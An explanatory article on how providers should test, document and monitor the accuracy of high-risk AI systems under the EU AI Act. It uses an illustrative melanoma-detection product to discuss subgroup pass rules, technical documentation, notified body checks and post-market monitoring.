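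Reweighting evens out errors for the people in one dataset. Smart Check was trained on past investigations of people chosen by caseworkers, who may have differed from the applicants in the pilot. Chance may also have contributed. Suppose a pilot includes 400 honest applicants from each of two groups, and the model flags 20% of one and 25% of the other. The margin of error on that five-point gap is nearly six points, so the gap could be due to chance.

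A provider that tests on data from new places or later periods should also break down those results by group. In Amsterdam, the ordinary test results incorrectly predicted which groups the errors would affect.

### Average, worst group or gap

The Act requires accuracy figures for groups but sets no pass mark for them. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues ask whether a system should meet its threshold for every relevant subgroup, but do not answer the question. A provider could apply its pass rule to the average, to the worst group or to the gap between groups. These rules can give different results, as these invented products show. The sensitivities are true values, so sampling error does not affect the results.

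| Product | Lighter skin | Darker skin | Average at least 90%? | Each group at least 90%? | Gap at most 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96% | 80% | Yes | No | No |
| B | 98% | 91% | Yes | Yes | No |
| C | 86% | 85% | No | No | Yes |

A rule based on the average counts every patient equally, so it favours the product that misses the fewest melanomas in total, and it needs the least data. But product A would pass, and its users with darker skin wouldn't know that the advertised 95% doesn't apply to them.

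A rule on the worst group prevents this, but good software often fails it. If the provider tests four groups with 200 melanomas each, software that detects 95% in every group has a 24% chance of passing in all four. With 400 per group, the chance rises to 88%, but the provider needs 1,600 melanomas in total. The rule also gives providers a reason to name few groups, since each one is another chance to fail. An assessor therefore has to judge the list of groups as well as the results.

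A rule that limits the performance gap between groups targets unequal treatment directly. It suits systems that distribute something scarce, such as software that ranks job applicants, where an error against one group gives another an advantage. For medical software it can do harm, because product C would pass and product B would fail, although B is better for everyone. A provider could also pass by making its software worse for the group it serves best.

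The result also depends on how the provider measures the gap. The lesion software missed 3.8% of melanomas on lighter skin and 20% on darker skin, a difference of about 16 points or a ratio of about five. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* reports the ratio of the worst group's error rate to the best group's, and several measures of how widely the rates are spread. Ratios make sense for rates that vary a thousandfold, but they can mislead when errors are rare. An algorithm with false match rates of one in ten million for one group and one in 100,000 for another has a ratio of 100. An algorithm with rates of one in 10,000 and one in 5,000 has a ratio of two, but it produces more false matches for both groups.

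For the lesion software, the best rule is to require the same minimum of 90% for every named group, since a missed melanoma is as dangerous on dark skin as on light. The provider should also report the gap between groups and investigate a large one, which may be caused by a fault it can correct.

The remaining groups, such as the 15 patients with darker skin, have too few cases to pass or fail. Treating "not shown to fail" as a pass would reward the provider for collecting little data. Excluding these patients from the intended purpose would deny them the product, and nurses would probably photograph them anyway. The provider could instead delay the launch until it has enough cases. Or it could state in the instructions that sensitivity on darker skin is unproven, and require a dermatologist to review every photograph of darker skin that the software clears. The reviews would protect patients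 in the meantime, and any melanomas the dermatologists found would add to the cases the provider needs.

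## Documenting the tests and judging the file

The lesion provider now has results for the whole test set, for each clinic, for blurred photographs and for patients with darker skin. An assessor who wasn't present at the tests has to judge these results from the technical documentation, so the provider must record enough for the assessor to trace each figure back to the cases used to calculate it.

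### What the file must contain

The Act's minimum list is on the European Commission's *Annex IV* page. These points bear most directly on tests:

| Point | Required content | In the lesion file |
|---|---|---|
| 1(a) | The version and its relation to earlier ones | Version 1.0, with a digest of the model |
| 2(g) | Test procedures, main characteristics of the test data, metrics, logs, and all test reports, dated and signed | 2,000 patients with 200 melanomas, and a report for every run |
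| 3 | Expected accuracy, overall and for specific groups | 95% and 85% overall, 12 of 15 melanomas on darker skin |
| 4 | Why the metrics suit the system | Why the provider reports sensitivity and specificity instead of plain accuracy |
| 6 | Changes over the system's lifecycle | A record of each retraining |
| 9 | The plan for monitoring after sale | How the provider will find missed melanomas |

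Point 2(g) requires "all test reports", which most naturally means that a provider who tried twenty candidate models on the test set should include twenty reports in the file. An assessor should ask for all twenty, even if the provider argues that the Annex covers only the system on sale and that the other nineteen models were different systems.

Annex IV also has gaps. It requires the provider to describe how it obtained and selected its training data, but only the "main characteristics" of its test data. It doesn't mention confidence intervals or the date the provider fixed its threshold. In its guide to technical documentation, AESIA (2025) proposes a minimum record for each test: the date, the data and system versions, the results and the signatures of the people responsible. The lesion provider should add the pass rule and its date, the number of earlier runs on the same patients, and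 the number of excluded cases with the reasons.

Software can pass a test that doesn't suit its purpose, so point 4 raises a separate issue from the test result. *prEN 18286* (2025), CEN-CENELEC's draft quality management standard, distinguishes verification, which confirms that a system meets specified requirements, from validation, which also requires those requirements to be adequate for the intended purpose. Validation in this sense is unrelated to validation data. Until there are harmonised standards for accuracy and robustness, point 7 requires the provider to describe its own solutions in detail.

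Smaller companies may use a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept. The form can shorten the descriptions, but it doesn't reduce the number of melanomas needed to support a claim. All providers must keep the documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market, but Article 18, which sets this period, doesn't list the test data. A provider could therefore keep the report and delete the photographs, and nobody could recheck a disputed diagnosis.

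### What users must be told

Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the instructions for use must give the level of accuracy and robustness against which the provider tested the system "and which can be expected". They must also describe known and foreseeable circumstances that could affect that level. The provider measures the tested level on past patients but predicts the expected level for the customer's patients.

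Annex IV requires accuracy by group in the technical documentation, but Article 13 requires it in the instructions only "when appropriate". A clinic may therefore never see a weak result that the notified body has read. The provider of the lesion software seems to have no good reason to withhold the result for darker skin, since a nurse could act on it by sending those patients to a dermatologist. The instructions must also cover the system's expected lifetime and any changes to the system that the provider had planned at the time of the assessment.

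### What a notified body can demand

When a system needs a notified body, the rules on the European Commission's *Annex VII* page let the body go well beyond reading the file:

- **Data.** Where its task requires it, the body gets full access to the training, validation and testing data, including by remote connection.
- **Further tests.** It may require the provider to supply more evidence or carry out more tests.
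- **Its own tests.** If the provider's tests don't satisfy the body, it must carry out adequate tests itself.
- **The model.** If all other reasonable means have proved insufficient, the body can make a reasoned request for access to the trained model and its parameters.

The body can use these powers to find different faults. By running the submitted version on the provider's 2,000 photographs, it can discover that the provider tested another version or left out difficult cases. But if some test patients also appear in the training data, it will get the same inflated result, and it has to compare the two sets of photographs to find them. Neither check shows whether the patients resemble those in family practices. The body needs new patients to test that, and Annex VII doesn't specify how many or where they should come from.

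The body can measure sensitivity without seeing the model's parameters, but access to the model helps with more specialised checks, such as whether its internal features can be used to identify which hospital took a photograph. If the provider built its product on another company's model, it may have no parameters to hand over. The amended Article 25(4) requires the two companies to specify in writing what information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The lesion provider should use that agreement to settle what access an assessor will have before it starts building.

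The lesion software goes through the procedure in device law, but the notified body has the same powers there. The amended Article 43(3), reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), applies these parts of Annex VII to regulated products. It also applies the rule that a provider whose training data fail the requirements must retrain the system before submitting a new application. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), a Commission proposal from December 2025 would make device law the primary framework for AI in medical devices.

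Applicants must also declare that they haven't lodged the same application with another notified body. Otherwise they could apply to several bodies and keep the most favourable decision, much as a company can publish only the best of its many leaderboard scores.

Under internal control, which covers most uses in Annex III, no outsider repeats the test before sale. A national authority can ask for the documentation later, but by then a hiring system may have ranked thousands of applicants. The accuracy requirements are the same as under assessment by a notified body, but an error is less likely to be found.

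A provider that uses internal control can still pay an independent laboratory to hold the test data and run the test. A European technical report, previewed in iTeh Standards' *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024), links testing to EN ISO/IEC 17025, the general standard for testing laboratories. The provider could reasonably ask for accreditation under that standard, but should check that the accreditation covers this kind of AI test.

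### An assessor's questions

An assessor should begin with the questions whose answers could make the rest of the file irrelevant. If the provider tested the wrong version of the system, for example, how well it chose the patients doesn't matter.

| Question | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|
| Which version did the provider test? | The report has no version number or digest, or they differ from the product's |
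| How did it draw the cases? | The file gives the patients' ages and sexes but not how they came to be included |
| Who had seen the cases? | The provider split the data by photograph, or kept no log of access |
| When did it fix the threshold? | The threshold first appears in a document written after the test |
| Which results did it leave out? | The totals don't add up, or the file contains a single run and no failures |
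| What happened at the worst site, severity and group? | The file contains only averages |

If the digest in the lesion provider's main report matches the product, the 95% and 85% were measured on the version being sold. The results from leaving out clinics A to E come from five other models, so they show how well models trained this way perform at new clinics but don't directly measure the product.

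The test patients came from the same clinics as the training data. Melanoma is present in 10% of them, compared with 1% of visits to family practices. The provider can correct for this difference in frequency, but not for the lack of family practice patients in the test.

Sixty of the 200 melanomas come from patients who also have photographs in the training set. Without those 60, the software detects 130 of 140 and fails, so the assessor should ask for a new test. Suppose the provider tests the same version on 2,000 new patients from the same clinics and gets the same results as before, including those for blur and darker skin. Because this is a second attempt, the assessor should lower the limit from 11 misses in 200 to ten, which keeps the total chance of a false pass over both attempts at 2.5%. The software missed exactly ten, so it passes.

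The provider recorded and dated both its 90% threshold and its pass rule before the first test. The pass rule needs a date too, because a later change to the permitted chance of error could turn a fail into a pass even if the threshold stayed the same.

Arithmetic can expose missing cases. A test on 200 melanomas can give a sensitivity of 95.0% or 95.5%, but not 95.3%. If the report gives 95.3%, the provider must have counted a different number, perhaps 181 out of 190, and should explain what happened to the other ten. The numbers of patients rejected and analysed should also add up to the number enrolled, because a sensitivity that leaves out rejected photographs can be far too high.

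**Worst results.** The software's weakest results call for different responses:

- At clinic E, a model trained without that clinic's data detected 78 of 100 melanomas. This is good evidence that sensitivity can fall below 90% at a new clinic, so the provider has to find the cause or restrict where it sells the software.
- On blurred photographs, the software missed 18 of 200, more than either limit allows. It needs to detect blur reliably and ask for another picture.
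- On darker skin, it detected 12 of 15. This is too few cases for a decision, so the provider needs more melanomas, or a dermatologist has to review the photographs that the software clears.

A notified body could reasonably accept a claim of 90% sensitivity on ordinary photographs at the clinics in the test. It should reject the same claim for family practices in three countries and require a further test there.

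### Two statements of performance

The lesion provider could truthfully write this in its instructions:

> We tested version 1.0 on 2,000 new patients at the five clinics that supplied its training data. It detected 190 of 200 melanomas (95%, confidence interval 91% to 98%) and cleared 1,530 of 1,800 benign lesions (85%, interval 83% to 87%). Sensitivity may be lower at other clinics. When we left each clinic out of training in turn, it ranged from 78% to 95%. Only 15 of the melanomas were on darker skin, and the software missed three, so a dermatologist should review every photograph of darker skin that it clears. Users should retake blurred photographs. We have not tested the software in family practices.

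A marketing department might prefer this:

> Our AI detects 95% of melanomas with 86% accuracy. We validated it on 2,000 patients at five clinics, and it performs reliably on all skin types and in everyday conditions.

Every number in the second statement is correct, but the statement presents the result of one test as a fact about all melanomas and cites 2,000 patients for a sensitivity measured on only 200. The claim about "all skin types" relies on 15 melanomas on darker skin, three of which the software missed. The claim about "everyday conditions" has no support, since the software failed on blurred photographs and the provider never tested it in a family practice.

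The longer statement is honest, but it would not let the provider sell to family practices either. Article 13 requires the provider to state the level of accuracy that users can expect, and the provider doesn't know it for those practices. Until it does, it has to limit the intended purpose to clinics like those in the test.

### When results expire

A test result applies to one version of a system under particular conditions, so a change in either can make the result out of date. The Act requires a new assessment for a narrower set of changes, which it calls substantial modifications. These are changes after sale that the provider did not foresee in the initial conformity assessment, and that either affect the system's compliance or alter its intended purpose.

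This definition is hard to apply in practice, because nobody can be sure whether retraining has affected compliance without running a test. Annex VII deals with this by requiring providers to report any change that could affect compliance. The notified body then decides whether the system needs a new assessment or only a supplement to its certificate. Article 43(3) does not extend this rule to regulated products, so device law governs the reporting of ordinary changes to the lesion software.

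| Change to the lesion product | Results that expire | Sensible retest |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on new photographs | All | The full test, on patients the developers have never used |
| New underlying model | All | The full test, on photographs taken after the new model's training data end |
| New phone or lens | Those for visits with the new device | Pictures of the same lesions with both devices, then melanomas photographed with the new one |
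| New risk score for referral | Sensitivity and specificity | New patients, if the provider chose the score using the test set |
| Sale in another country | None for existing customers | A shifted test in that country |
| Updated software library | Possibly none | A comparison of the old and new outputs |

The last comparison takes little work because the photographs don't need diagnoses. If both versions give the same answers on 3,000 photographs, the true rate of changed answers is probably below 0.1%. The photographs should include many melanomas, because a fault that affects only melanomas would hardly show up in a sample of ordinary visits.

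AESIA recommends comparing test results before and after every update. In its example, a provider speeds up its promotion software by changing libraries and adding parallel computing, then writes an update sheet. The sheet covers the new processing time but does not compare accuracy. An assessor should ask for that comparison, since a change made only for speed can still alter the results.

A provider can also describe planned changes in the original file. If the lesion provider intends to retrain twice a year, it can specify the training procedure, the kinds of data it will add and the test each release must pass. Retraining within that plan is not a substantial modification, but each release still needs its own test on new patients.

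### Checking the estimate after sale

Patients and clinics can change even if the software doesn't. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime so they can evaluate whether it still complies. The Commission originally had to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans by February 2026. Under the 2026 amendment, shown on the Future of Life Institute's *Chapter IX* page, it must instead issue guidance with a template by 2 September 2027, three months before the requirements apply to the uses in Annex III. Makers of medical devices may add the required elements to the monitoring plans they already have under device law.

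The easiest figure for the lesion provider to monitor is the share of patients the software refers. If 1% of lesions are melanomas and the test results hold, this share should be 15.8%. A share of 9% would suggest that family practices see plainer moles than the test clinics did. But the share is almost useless for checking sensitivity, because it would still be 14.9% if the software missed every melanoma.

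Missed melanomas are harder to count because patients whom the software clears usually go home without a biopsy. In 10,000 visits, the software would miss five melanomas among about 8,420 cleared patients if its sensitivity were 95%, and 20 if it were 80%. A dermatologist who examined a random 1,000 of the cleared patients would find an average of 0.6 melanomas in the first case and 2.4 in the second, a difference too small to detect reliably. Where the law allows it, the provider would do better to link its records to a cancer registry and look for melanomas diagnosed in the following year, although a few of those will have developed after the visit.

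Once the provider knows the outcome for 200 melanomas from real use, it can check its original claim. If the software missed 11 or fewer, the data support a sensitivity of at least 90%. If it missed 30 or more, the data show that sensitivity is below 90%. Any number in between is inconclusive, and the provider should keep collecting cases. If the provider treated 12 or more misses as a sign of failure, software that really detects 95% of melanomas would trigger a false alarm three times in ten.

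In its guide to monitoring, AESIA advises providers to keep a history of results so that they notice a slow decline. Its example is a system whose accuracy falls from 99.8% to 99.6% and then 99.2%, where the minimum is 98%. The advice is good, but the example needs a sample size. With 500 cases in each test, those figures would mean one, two and four errors, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

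When software recommends promotions, nobody can observe how a rejected employee would have performed in the new job. AESIA suggests having human resources staff judge a control sample of employees without the software, then comparing their decisions with the software's. This measures agreement, so it can't reveal a bias that the staff and the software share. Retraining the software only on promotions it recommended will strengthen its original preferences, and including the staff's decisions from the control sample helps to prevent this.

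### Cards, checklists and frameworks

AESIA's guide to accuracy recommends two documents beyond the legal minimum. A model card describes the model, its purpose, the metrics and why the provider chose them, how the provider calculated the results, and how uncertain they are. A dataset card describes where the data came from. The guide acknowledges that a model card's reliability depends on the person who writes it.

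One of its examples shows that a complete card can still contain weak evidence. For software that detects false complaints, the provider lists perplexity among its measures of accuracy. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text, so a model could score well on it and still misclassify complaints. An assessor should ask for the share of true complaints that the software labels false, since AESIA considers that error the worst.

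A checklist is better for finding what is missing. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) turns Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV into guiding questions for providers of hiring software, developed with software and compliance staff at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. The paper's example uses another company's general-purpose model to extract information from CVs, compare it with a job description and rank the applicants. A test that starts from structured records would miss extraction errors, including those caused by unusual CV layouts.

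Punzi and colleagues also examine information that the provider of hiring software may be unable to get from the model's supplier. This makes their checklist the most useful of these tools for products built on somebody else's model. They have not evaluated it empirically, so there is no evidence yet that providers who use it produce better files.

Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, cover the Act's requirements for high-risk systems more broadly. They sort 66 methods of checking into controls, which examine documents and procedures, and tests, which measure how a system behaves. Only 13 of the methods are tests. They also record whether each method applies to the data, the model, the provider's processes or the final product. These classifications help a provider see where its file has paperwork but no measurements.

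The only method the framework lists under "accuracy and uncertainty" is checking whether a model's confidence scores match its performance. This can't replace measuring sensitivity. In a test set where 10% of the lesions are melanomas, a program that gave every lesion a 10% risk of melanoma would match the overall frequency perfectly but couldn't tell a melanoma from a harmless mole. The framework calls for performance evidence under technical documentation, but it doesn't specify a pass rule or a sample size.

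The framework is useful for planning the lesion provider's file, and AESIA's cards are useful for presenting the results, but neither can establish that the results are sufficient. A planned European standard, prEN 18285, may give assessors more guidance. According to VDE, a German technology association, it will set out phases of assessment for notified bodies and the types of evidence they need for each requirement.

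Accounts of how assessors have judged test results are hard to find, which isn't surprising a year before the first high-risk requirements apply. The Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública (2025), Spain's digital ministry, presented AESIA's guides as a product of the country's regulatory sandbox, but the guides use illustrative examples and don't report how assessors judged any participant's test evidence. Buscemi and colleagues apply their framework to a real system for detecting cyberattacks inside vehicles, at the vehicle maker Scania. That work was a research collaboration and was still under way when they published, so it doesn't show what a notified body would accept. More evidence may come from other countries' sandboxes, since the amended Act requires every member state to have at least one operating by 2 August 2027.
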